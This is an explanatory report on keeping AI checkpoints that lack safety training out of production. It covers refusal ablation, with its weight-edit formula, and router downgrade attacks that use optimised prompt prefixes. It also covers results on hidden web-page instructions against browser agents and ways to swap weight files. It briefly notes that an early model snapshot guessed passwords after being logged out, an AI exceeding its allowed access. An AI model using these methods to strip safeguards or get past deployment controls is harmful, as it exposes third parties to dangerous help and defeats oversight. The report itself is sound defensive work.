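# Preventing deployment of earlier AI model versions that lack safety training

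## What an earlier model version is and why it may be dangerous

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights at different stages of training, so a company that offers one model usually has many other versions it could run instead. Some of these will answer almost any request, including requests for help with a weapon or a break-in, because they were saved before the model was trained to refuse or because someone deliberately trained them to stop refusing.

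Keeping an earlier version without safety training out of public service is a harder engineering problem than it looks. The unsafe version typically has the same size and format as the safe one, and the same servers can load it. It will also pass a check of where the file came from, because the developer made it.

### From pretraining to filters

A developer first pretrains a model by training its weights to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, gives this order for its latest releases in its Transparency Hub and says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written constitution. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful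 requests and behave as intended. A copy saved before safety training has most of the finished model's knowledge but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, partly so that a crashed run can resume and partly for testing. Each saved version, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a working model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July of that year, covers tests on several snapshots as well as on the final model. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught an early snapshot guessing passwords after an accidental logout from a service.

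Alongside the snapshots there is usually a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Testers want it because when a model refuses a dangerous task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. The label covers more than one training method, though. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic variously describes the helpful-only version as lacking any safeguards, as having its harmlessness safeguards removed, and as having "reduced harmlessness training". These descriptions could refer to the same model or to three different ones.

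A deployed version includes filters and a system prompt as well as the model's weights. Filters are separate programs or models that check inputs or outputs and block some of them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation. The developer can change the product by changing either of these, even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two releases with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. An engineer who put the Mythos configuration on the public service would be deploying the wrong version, even though the weights were correct.

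A model's behavior also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and rated 69% of them appropriate with no system prompt and 90% on its consumer site, which uses Anthropic's own system prompt (both ±9 points). Safeguards also change between versions. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions the "initial version" of one safeguard in an entry dated two days after publication.

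Strictly, a model version is one particular release bundle. A release bundle is everything that determines how the model behaves when served: the weights, any adapters (small add-on weight files), the tokenizer that splits text into units, the system prompt, the filters, the settings and the serving code.

### Why dates do not order versions by safety

Calling the dangerous versions "earlier" is slightly misleading, because the term here means less safeguarded, regardless of date. A helpful-only version can easily be newer than the safe release it resembles. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software that turns a finished, safety-trained model into a helpful-only version. A developer can do the same to its own product the week after launch.

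Names are also an unreliable way to tell versions apart. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, the previous versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed in use in its coding product, Codex. Two different models were then in service under each name, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes them by month of release.

Developers can deliberately release newer models with older safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 with broader biology safeguards than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic released the smaller Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5's July safeguards, because it judged Haiku 5.5 less capable in biology and so less in need of the broader set. That decision seems reasonable, but nobody could tell from the release dates that Haiku 5.5 had the older safeguards.

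Refusal rates do not always rise from one version to the next either. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks when tested without the extra safeguards used in products. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports 79.5% on a test described the same way. The test conditions may have changed somewhat, so the exact difference deserves little weight. Still, Opus 5.5 appears to refuse harmful computer tasks less often, though it has broader biology safeguards, so which version is less safeguarded depends on the type of harm. The developer therefore has to decide which versions may run case by case, because a rule like "always run the newest file" does not account for these differences.

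### How much difference the safeguards make

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the difference on models whose weights anyone can download. They used the chat versions of Meta's Llama-3 in five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They made versions without safeguards either by further training on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which needs no training. Refusal ablation compares the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction r associated with refusing. The method then removes the part of every weight matrix W that writes along r, replacing W with W − (r rᵀ/‖r‖²)W.

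The researchers tested knowledge and compliance separately. To test knowledge of biology, they used part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test whose mostly harmless questions stand in for hazardous knowledge. They read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D, so a tendency to refuse could not lower the score. To test compliance, they wrote 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons with the help of another language model, and an automated judge decided whether each response complied. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to get what they call effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is the difference in that product between a model and a version of it without safeguards.

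The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The score is the product of accuracy and compliance. By a rough calculation, a model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 at 5% compliance and about 0.81 at 95%, while a model with 55% accuracy scores only about 0.52 at 95% compliance. The gap widens as models grow because refusals keep the safeguarded score near zero at almost every size, while the unsafeguarded score rises with accuracy. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, which complied far more often than the other original models even with its safeguards intact.

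The twins were also decent models in other respects. A judge model rated the fine-tuned twins' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, with a smaller gap for larger models. Refusal ablation barely reduced the quality of the answers.

I would not read 0.81 as even a rough probability of harm. A model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test and still write useless instructions, and random guessing among four letters scores 25% on average. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their product may overestimate the danger if models do worse on real dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. They studied only two model families, and could only fine-tune a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. They also made all their twins from finished models and did not test a developer's own checkpoint from before safety training.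 The compliance result seems more reliable than the product, and it matters most here because a forgotten checkpoint lacks the training that kept compliance under 5%.

How far the result generalizes depends on the kind of safeguard. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish between removing dangerous knowledge from a model, training it to refuse requests, adding controls such as filters, and limiting who gets access. If a developer strips documents about biological weapons from the pretraining data, every checkpoint of that model, including those with no safety training, is trained without them. If the developer instead removes the knowledge by "unlearning" after pretraining, earlier checkpoints still have it. Refusal training and filters, which the commercial models discussed here rely on heavily, leave the knowledge in every version.

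For those commercial models, the best evidence comes from the developers, who hold the unsafeguarded weights. Anthropic put the helpful-only version of Opus 5 in a simulated social media environment and told it to run a weeks-long campaign, either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. The model had to obtain accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, post, track results, and deal with bans and rate limits. Over eight attempts at the hardest setting, its median scores were 23.5 out of 32 for the voter suppression campaign and 26.0 for the polarisation campaign. The helpful-only version of the previous Opus model, 4.8, had scored 21.0 and 24.0.

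These scores reflect a fairly competent simulated campaign. The fully trained Opus 5 has no score because it refused to take part. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need a human to direct many steps of a real operation. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores appear to have reached the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people.

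Anthropic's biology results also cannot give a safety gap, because the company tested several snapshots and the helpful-only version but published only the highest score for each test. Opus 5's scores of 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, are therefore the best that any tested version achieved. The highest score is arguably the right one for judging what a misplaced checkpoint might be able to do.

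Filters alone can make a model much safer, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic tested browser agents (models that operate a web browser) against hidden instructions that professional attackers had planted in web pages, with ten attempts in each of 129 test environments. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, Opus 4.8 followed the hidden instructions at least once in 81 environments. With the company's strongest protective layer added, that number fell to 1. For Opus 5 it fell from 11 to 0, so the newer model depends less on the filter. An old release bundle with good weights but no filter can therefore be unsafe to deploy, though the attacks in this test would harm the user rather than a third party.

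An earlier version is more dangerous when the underlying model is more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September, states that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections because of this. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the new restrictions, which suggests that OpenAI considers the stored copies dangerous too.

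### Three versions of one model

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model whose weights fill an 800 GB file. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 400 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest Llama model in the safety gap study. The model has three versions. Version 1 has no safety training, version 2 has safety training and an early filter, and version 3 is the current version that serves the public.

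The developer now wants version 3 to run in production, meaning on the servers that answer real users, and never wants version 1 to run there. Version 2 is weaker than version 3, but the developer may bring it back temporarily if version 3 turns out to have a serious fault.

The version numbers run in order of safety only because the developer assigned them that way. If a tester made a helpful-only copy of version 3 next month and called it "version 4", any rule that prefers higher numbers would choose the copy over version 3. The copy should be grouped with version 1 when deciding which models may run.

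### The tools

Enforcing such a rule requires a few standard computer security tools. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line system prompt or the whole 800 GB. Changing a single bit gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies a file's contents more reliably than a name like "model-v3-final", which could be given to any file.

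A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The developer signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Encryption, by contrast, makes the weights unusable to anyone who lacks the decryption key. Whoever controls that key therefore controls whether the model can run, even after the encrypted file has been copied to many disks.

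A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary means. A measurement is a digest of software or data that the machine has loaded, recorded either by the hardware or by software that the hardware has already measured. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of those measurements, which a remote party can check without trusting the operator's word. The key service, often called a key management service (KMS), holds the decryption keys and controls their release.

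In version-binding, the developer encrypts the model weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose attestation shows the measurements of an approved version. A server set up to run anything else cannot decrypt the weights.

### Downgrade attacks

Even when all these tools work correctly, a server can load version 1 if nobody removed it from the approved list. Security engineers know this kind of failure from downgrade attacks, in which someone makes a system use an older, weaker version that it still accepts as authentic.

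TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, provides an example. A browser and a server begin a connection by agreeing on a version of the protocol. Suppose both support TLS 1.2 but also keep SSL 3.0, a predecessor from the 1990s, to work with old equipment. Browsers used to treat a failed connection as a sign that the server was outdated and retry with an older version. An attacker on the network between the two could break each attempt until the browser offered SSL 3.0. The server would accept because it still supported SSL 3.0, and the attacker could then exploit the old protocol's weaknesses without ever having to defeat TLS 1.2 or forge anything.

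Like SSL 3.0, version 1 of the model is genuine but outdated. The developer made it and may well have signed it, and the signature does not expire on its own. An attacker who gets a server to load version 1 does not need to find a flaw in version 3 or steal the signing key. An engineer could also load it accidentally by restoring the wrong backup.

The eventual remedy for SSL 3.0 was for browsers and servers to stop accepting it entirely. A developer can likewise remove version 1 from production, as long as testers can run it elsewhere. Version 2 is harder to handle because the developer must be able to restore it if something goes wrong, while preventing everyone else from restoring it during normal operation.

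## How an earlier version comes to be served

Version 1 can end up answering users even after its developer has decided that it must never serve the public. The ways this can happen differ mainly in how much access they require. It can happen without an attacker, if someone points a name at the wrong files or restores an old backup. Steering the software that distributes requests takes only a user account. Swapping a file requires write access to storage, and editing a key release policy requires administrative rights over the key service. An insider with deployment rights can deploy the model. A thief needs deep access only to copy the weights, because the copy then runs on the thief's own machines.

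### Mistakes in ordinary operation

Production software usually refers to a model by an alias rather than by its digest. An alias is a readable name, such as "production", that points to one release bundle, so engineers can change the model by editing a line. If an engineer points the alias at version 1, each server downloads 800 GB of correctly formatted weights and starts normally. The team running the service would see healthy machines and fluent answers. Results on general knowledge tests would probably look normal too, since version 1 has most of version 3's knowledge. The mistake would show up only in tests that include requests version 3 refuses.

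Even if nobody makes a mistake, a user can sometimes get an earlier version by requesting it by name, because the public interface still accepts old model names. AATMF's *Version Downgrade Attacks*, a short entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends letting only administrators choose versions and raising an alert when someone requests an old one. The entry includes no actual cases.

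Old instructions can also come back while the weights stay the same. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company then removed the deprecated code and began publishing the system prompt.

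On that account, a check of Grok's weights would have passed. A useful check has to cover the whole release bundle, including any text that other code inserts at runtime. But xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If those new instructions contributed, a search for outdated files would have caught only part of the problem, because the weekend change was current and intended.

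Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a different kind of accident that summer. From 5 August, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window of one million tokens (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user reached a wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

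Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the error began. Its usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

Suppose the wrong servers had held version 1. An operator could send test requests that version 3 always refuses and check whether any are answered. If 0.8% of requests reach the wrong servers, and each test request is routed independently, the chance that at least one of n tests reaches them is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. A 95% chance takes about 373 tests, each in a fresh session because of the sticky routing. On Google's cloud platform the misrouted share was below 0.0004%, and at that rate a 95% chance takes roughly 750,000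 tests. Checking each machine before it receives any traffic takes far less work and is equally effective however little traffic the machine gets.

Another bug described in the same postmortem began when Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next token. The rewrite removed a workaround from December 2024, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. A change to the serving code alone can therefore make a model's answers worse. Behavioural tests can also miss the effects of an intended change. InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shipped a system prompt that limited answer length, after weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Broader tests then found a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic reverted the prompt four days after release. A digest check would have passed that prompt because Anthropic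 meant to deploy it.

Neither the Grok incident nor Anthropic's misrouting involved serving a model without safety training, and none of the other public accounts cited here describes such a case. This is weak reassurance, because a developer that caught the mistake early might never publish it.

A restored backup is harder to catch than a wrong alias. After a disk failure, an engineer might restore a whole server from a copy made when version 2 was current. The restored machine then has version 2's weights and early filter, and perhaps the list of approved versions from the same day. Everything on the machine is consistent, and the recovery looks successful to the operator. The approved list therefore has to come from somewhere that the backup does not restore.

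A deployment check is the main control for both kinds of mistake. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that files must pass before they enter a trusted environment. The gate checks signed claims about a file's origin and test results, scans the file for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The signatures tie the claims to the file's digest, so renaming the file does not affect the decision. This is a position paper with no measurements yet, and it mainly addresses malicious files from outside suppliers. Version 1 comes from inside the developer and could have a valid signature, so the developer's gate would need a stricter rule that admits only files whose digests are on the current production list.

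### Requests that go to an older model

A service may run several approved models at once and use a router, a program that chooses one of them for each request. Most routers exist to save money. A typical router estimates the probability that an expensive, stronger model would answer better than a cheap, weaker one, and uses the stronger model only if the estimate reaches a set threshold. The estimate depends on the text of the request, so whoever writes the request can influence which model answers it.

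Sometimes the operator wants the older model to answer. Under the policy in *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI may reroute requests that look like risky security work from its coding models to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is safer here because it is less capable and can give less help to someone with harmful plans in biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the automated checks also cover files and web search results, which can trigger a fallback that the user didn't cause.

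Outages also cause switches between models. In July 2026, GitHub automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex while the model's provider was returning errors (GitHub, 2026). An operator therefore can't treat every answer from an older model as a fault, and needs a log of which model answered each request and why.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested whether a malicious user could make a router send prompts to a weaker model instead of a stronger one. They had four open-source routers choose between GPT-4o, the stronger model, and Mixtral-8x7B. Their test set had 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 direct requests and four disguised forms of each. On its own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, while Mixtral did so for 76%. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half of the prompts went to each model. They then added a short optimised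 text to the start of every prompt and counted how many prompts previously sent to GPT-4o went to Mixtral instead.

Between 5.5% and 92.4% of the prompts that had been going to the safer model moved to Mixtral, depending on the router and on what the attacker knew about it. In the worst case, the attacker could see the router's scores, 96.2% of all prompts went to Mixtral, and the share of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Mixtral's own rate of harmful answers was 76% and the other model's was 10.4%, so this split would give 0.962 × 76 + 0.038 × 10.4 ≈ 73.5%, almost exactly the measured rate. The added text therefore seems to have done little beyond changing which model answered. The same arithmetic explains the 42.8% before the attack, when half the prompts already went to Mixtral.

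Attackers without access to the router's scores moved between 10% and 63% of the prompts. A real outsider might move fewer, because the researchers prepared this attack using the same four routers they later attacked. One router, a fine-tuned language model, also held up well against the attacks that used inside knowledge, and harmful answers fell slightly.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers attacks in which a user gets the expensive model for the price of the cheap one. It also reports tests of downgrade attacks, which used ordinary questions and full knowledge of the router, and moved between 1% and 80% of questions to the weaker model. With one router, each of four plainly worded instructions meant to obtain the stronger model instead sent the weaker model every school maths question that would have gone to the stronger one.

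All these downgrade figures come from open-source routers, and a commercial service might do better or worse. A router can also choose poorly even when nobody is attacking it. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), most prompts from a standard harmful set went to the weaker model, which raised the success rate of attacks. Harmful requests are often short, so a router may classify them as easy.

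A router can only choose among models that some server has loaded. If no production server can decrypt version 1, no request can reach it, however it is worded. The remaining risk is a weaker version that the operator has approved, such as version 2 during an emergency. While such a version is in use, the operator should run the current filter on every request, whichever model answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) also recommends basing routing decisions on trusted information, such as the account type and the task that the calling program declares, so that a user's text cannot relax the rules. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that caught over 99% of the known attacks and wrongly flagged under 2.5% of normal requests, though an attacker who knows about the detector might well evade it more often.

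The simplest defence is to serve one approved model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that this may be nearly as safe as choosing a model for each request. The paper tested a router, which picks the safest model for each request, on categories of harmful request that were absent from its training data. Compared with a single model chosen in advance, the router reduced the rate of harmful answers by 0.7 percentage points with two models to choose from and by 3.1 with 44. In most cases it picked that same model for every request. The router did better when the test requests resembled its training data. The study does not settle whether an operator can afford to give up the savings from cheaper models.

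### Attackers who can change stored files

The deployment check works against honest mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat it, so a simple script that compares digests and stops the server if they differ could be enough. Someone who can write to the storage system, but has no rights over the servers or keys, might deliberately try to get past the check.

This attacker could overwrite version 3's weight file with version 1's and keep version 3's filename. The two files are the same size, and the next server to restart would load the replacement. An operator who reads the storage log might notice the unexpected write. A digest stored next to the file does not help much, because the attacker can replace it too.

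A signed manifest is better because the attacker cannot sign a new one. But version 1 may have its own genuine manifest, and if the attacker copies that along with the weights, every signature will be valid. The server therefore has to require the manifest of a currently approved version. It also has to check the weights as it loads them, because an earlier check would miss a later swap.

Encryption helps if each version has its own key. An attacker can still replace version 3's encrypted file with version 1's, but the server cannot run version 1 unless the key service releases its key. If the attacker might also control the server, the key service cannot rely on a script running there, because the attacker could edit the script to report success. The key service needs an attestation from the machine instead.

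### Insiders and thieves

Cryptography enforces whatever rule the authorised people have set. Someone who can edit the key release policy can add version 1's measurements to it, and the key service will then release the key as the changed policy allows. The operator would see a valid policy change followed by normal operation.

An insider with deployment rights may be able to serve an earlier version without changing the policy. If one person can sign a release, approve it and put it on the servers, that person can rename version 1 and release it as "version 4". The records would show a complete release with valid signatures. The remedy is to bar the person who prepares a release from approving it, and to keep the logs where neither the preparer nor the approver can alter them. Two people working together can still defeat these controls, as can an attacker who has taken over both their accounts.

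Divided authority also depends on the second person knowing what they are approving. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some models used only inside AI companies, such as copies made for safety research, may never go through a risk evaluation, and it argues for a full inventory of them. Without one, a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar digest has nothing to compare it with. The essay puts the leading companies' security at roughly Level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not the best-equipped states. This is one commentator's estimate, and it is weak evidence of how any particular company controls deployment.

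A thief who hosts the model elsewhere escapes all of the operator's checks. The thief's machines have no approved list, and they do not need the key service if the stolen weights are already decrypted. The operator might see only a large outgoing transfer. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its network. Copying out version 1's 800 GB would take about 1.8 hours at one gigabit per second and about 7.4 days at ten megabits per second, so the slower rate gives the security team a much better chance of noticing the transfer.

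The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, without taking its weights. Version-binding would not have stopped this, because the servers could have been running the version Anthropic intended. It does help against someone who copies encrypted weights from storage, as long as the key never leaves approved machines.

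The table sets each route against its main control.

| Route | Who can do it | What the operator would see | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken alias or configuration | An engineer, by accident | Healthy servers; fewer refusals | Check the whole release bundle before serving |
| Restored backup | An engineer or automatic recovery | A successful recovery | Keep the approved list outside the backup |
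| Router picks an older model | Any user, an outage or the router itself | A different model name in the log, if the service records it | Load only approved models and filter every request |
| Swapped files in storage | Anyone with write access to storage | An unexpected write; otherwise a normal start | Signed manifest of a current version, checked at loading; a separate key for each version |
| Edited key release policy | A key service administrator | A valid policy change | Second approver and a protected log |
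| Insider deployment | Staff who can sign and release | A normal release with valid signatures | Separate people to prepare and approve; model inventory |
| Theft and hosting elsewhere | An intruder or insider who can copy the weights | Possibly a large outgoing transfer | Encrypted weights, keys confined to approved machines, limits on outgoing data |

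## Defining a version and proving which one is loaded

A server can reject the wrong version only if its operator has defined the right one exactly. A model's name does not identify its exact files, and a digest of the weight file does not cover the rest of the release bundle.

Suppose an engineer pairs version 3's weights with the early filter from version 2. The weight digest is correct, but users get a combination nobody has tested. An old system prompt or an adapter can cause the same problem. Adapters are easy to overlook because they are small, often 1% of the size of the weights or less, and the serving code can apply them in memory without changing the weight file on disk. Dombrowski and colleagues undid refusal training with 51 examples, and someone could store the result of similar training as an adapter.

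### A manifest for version 3

The developer therefore defines version 3 by a manifest, which lists every part of the release bundle with its digest. For the 800 GB model, the manifest might look like this:

| Entry | What the manifest records | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the 800 GB file | Version 1's weights under version 3's name |
| Adapters | "None", or the digest of each | An adapter that undoes refusal training |
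| Tokenizer | Digest | Text reaches the model in a form it was not trained on |
| System prompt | Digest of the fixed text | Old instructions come back |
| Filters | Digests of the filter model and its thresholds | Version 2's filter, or a threshold so high that nothing is blocked |
| Settings | Digest of the configuration file | Someone switches the filter off |
| Serving code | Digest of the program image | Code that skips the filter |
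| Purpose and number | "Production", 3 | A test release reaches users |

To enforce the "none" in the adapter row, a server has to refuse any file that the manifest does not list. If it checked only the listed files, it would accept an extra adapter placed beside them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests that sites hosting models could reject unlisted components in the same way.

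Part of a system prompt may change with each request, such as the date or the user's name, so the manifest cannot include a digest of the full prompt in advance. It can include digests of the fixed text and of the code that fills in the rest. xAI traced the fault in Grok to this kind of code.

The manifest also has to tie each digest to a file name. In February 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, a service Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs so that Meta itself could not read them. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found that the service's digest for a folder of weights or prompts left out the file names. The software hashed each file, sorted the hashes by file name, and hashed the sequence.

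For example, a folder might hold an old prompt in "archive.txt" and the current one in "prompt.txt". Its digest is H(H(old) || H(current)), where H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. If someone renames "prompt.txt" to "unused.txt" and then "archive.txt" to "prompt.txt", the old prompt's file still comes first alphabetically, so the digest doesn't change, but the server loads the old prompt.

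The reviewers rated this finding low. Meta left it unresolved, arguing that these files cannot run unmeasured code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult. That may be a fair answer for protecting messages, but it is not enough for controlling model versions, because swapping one prompt or weight file for another changes the model's behaviour without running new code. In the short term, the reviewers recommended packing the folder into an archive that keeps the names, and hashing the archive.

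Developers may also serve quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Version 3 takes 800 GB at two bytes per weight, 400 GB at one byte and 200 GB at half a byte. Each copy has its own digest, and rounding the weights may change some of the model's answers, possibly including whether it refuses a borderline request. The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign every derived copy, including quantized ones. It is probably best to give each copy its own manifest, which also records the digest of the original's manifest. The developer can then approve the 400 GB copy after testing it and hold back the 200 GB one.

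### What a signature proves

The developer then signs the manifest. One public format for this is OMS, the model signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS puts the signature in a separate file that lists everything in the bundle with its hash. One signature can therefore cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, and the publisher does not have to alter the model files. According to OpenSSF's announcement of version 1.0 of its signing software, the signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a system built on short-lived certificates.

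NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The company signs each model just before publication, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks them against each other with an open-source tool.

If a model is signed only just before publication, an insider could alter it between the end of training and the signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also recommends checking the signature straight after download and again just before loading the weights into memory.

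A valid signature does not prove that the version is current. If the developer signed version 1 for its testers, a tool that checks the signature will still accept it next year. Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key can produce new signatures, but signatures made before the certificate expires stay valid. A signature also does not prove that the model behaves well. As Tan and colleagues point out, an integrity check cannot rule out a backdoor, since the model may already have had one when the developer signed it.

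A manifest can carry further signed claims, such as a test score or details of the training process, but all of these can be true of an outdated model. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves the final decision to the user's deployment policy, which may include rules that no signature certifies, such as "Version 3 is the one approved for production." The operator has to store such a rule somewhere they can update it.

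### The cost of hashing 800 GB

Checking version 3 against its manifest means hashing all 800 GB. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so several processor cores cannot share the work on one digest. If a core hashes 1 GB per second, for example, the whole file takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Hess and colleagues reproduce the settings for WhatsApp's check of its model files, which limit the check to 1,800 seconds. Checking 800 GB in that time would require an average of about 0.44 GB per second, including the time to fetch the data. A single core could do that under the assumption above. But waiting 13 minutes for each new server is a nuisance when traffic surges, and the delay gives engineers a reason to turn the check off.

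Large models are usually hashed in pieces. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests one hash over all the files for a small model, a hash per file for a larger one, and hashes of parts of files for the largest. The OpenSSF library can hash files whole or in shards, using SHA-256 or BLAKE2, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Sixteen cores hashing 1 GB per second each would finish an 800 GB file in 50 seconds, provided the storage can deliver 16 GB per second. If it delivers only 5 GB per second, reading the file takes 160 seconds however many cores are available. The server has to read the weights anyway, so hashing them during the same read adds little time.

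A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets one short digest represent all the pieces. A program splits the 800 GB into 200,000 blocks of 4 MB and hashes each one. It then joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one digest, called the root, remains. This takes 18 rounds, because 200,000 is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144). The manifest needs to record only the root.

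To check one block, the server hashes its 4 MB and combines the result with one neighbouring digest in each of the 18 rounds. The block is genuine if the final result equals the root. The neighbouring digests take up 576 bytes, and the check takes about 4 milliseconds at 1 GB per second. If an attacker changes a block or moves it elsewhere in the file, the final result does not match the root.

The server can therefore check each block when it first reads it. If ten machines each hold a tenth of the weights, each needs to check only its own 20,000 blocks. Checking on demand helps less when a model uses all its weights for every token, because the server needs every block before its first answer. At this size, a plain list of block digests would work nearly as well as a tree, since 200,000 digests of 32 bytes take up only 6.4 MB.

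### Measured boot

So far the server has been checking itself, which proves nothing to an outside party. Measured boot provides evidence the operator cannot rewrite. Each piece of software measures the next before starting it, and the hardware keeps the results in protected registers. On many machines these are the platform configuration registers (PCRs) of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its virtual equivalent.

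Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it, using this rule:

new = H(old || digest)

The old value is the register's current value, and the digest is the measurement of the next component. The process runs as follows for one register and a simplified server.

1. When the machine starts, the register holds zeros: R₀ = 0.
2. The hardware, or a small piece of code that nobody can change, measures the firmware: R₁ = H(R₀ || firmware).
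3. The firmware measures the operating system kernel and its start-up options: R₂ = H(R₁ || kernel).
4. The kernel measures the loader, the program that will read the weights and serve the model: R₃ = H(R₂ || loader).

In these formulas, "firmware" and the other names stand for the digest of each component. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A modified kernel cannot avoid being recorded, because the firmware records its digest before the kernel runs. To restore the expected value, the kernel would need to find a digest x for which H(R₂ || x) equals that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Restarting the machine clears the register, but measurement then starts again from the first step.

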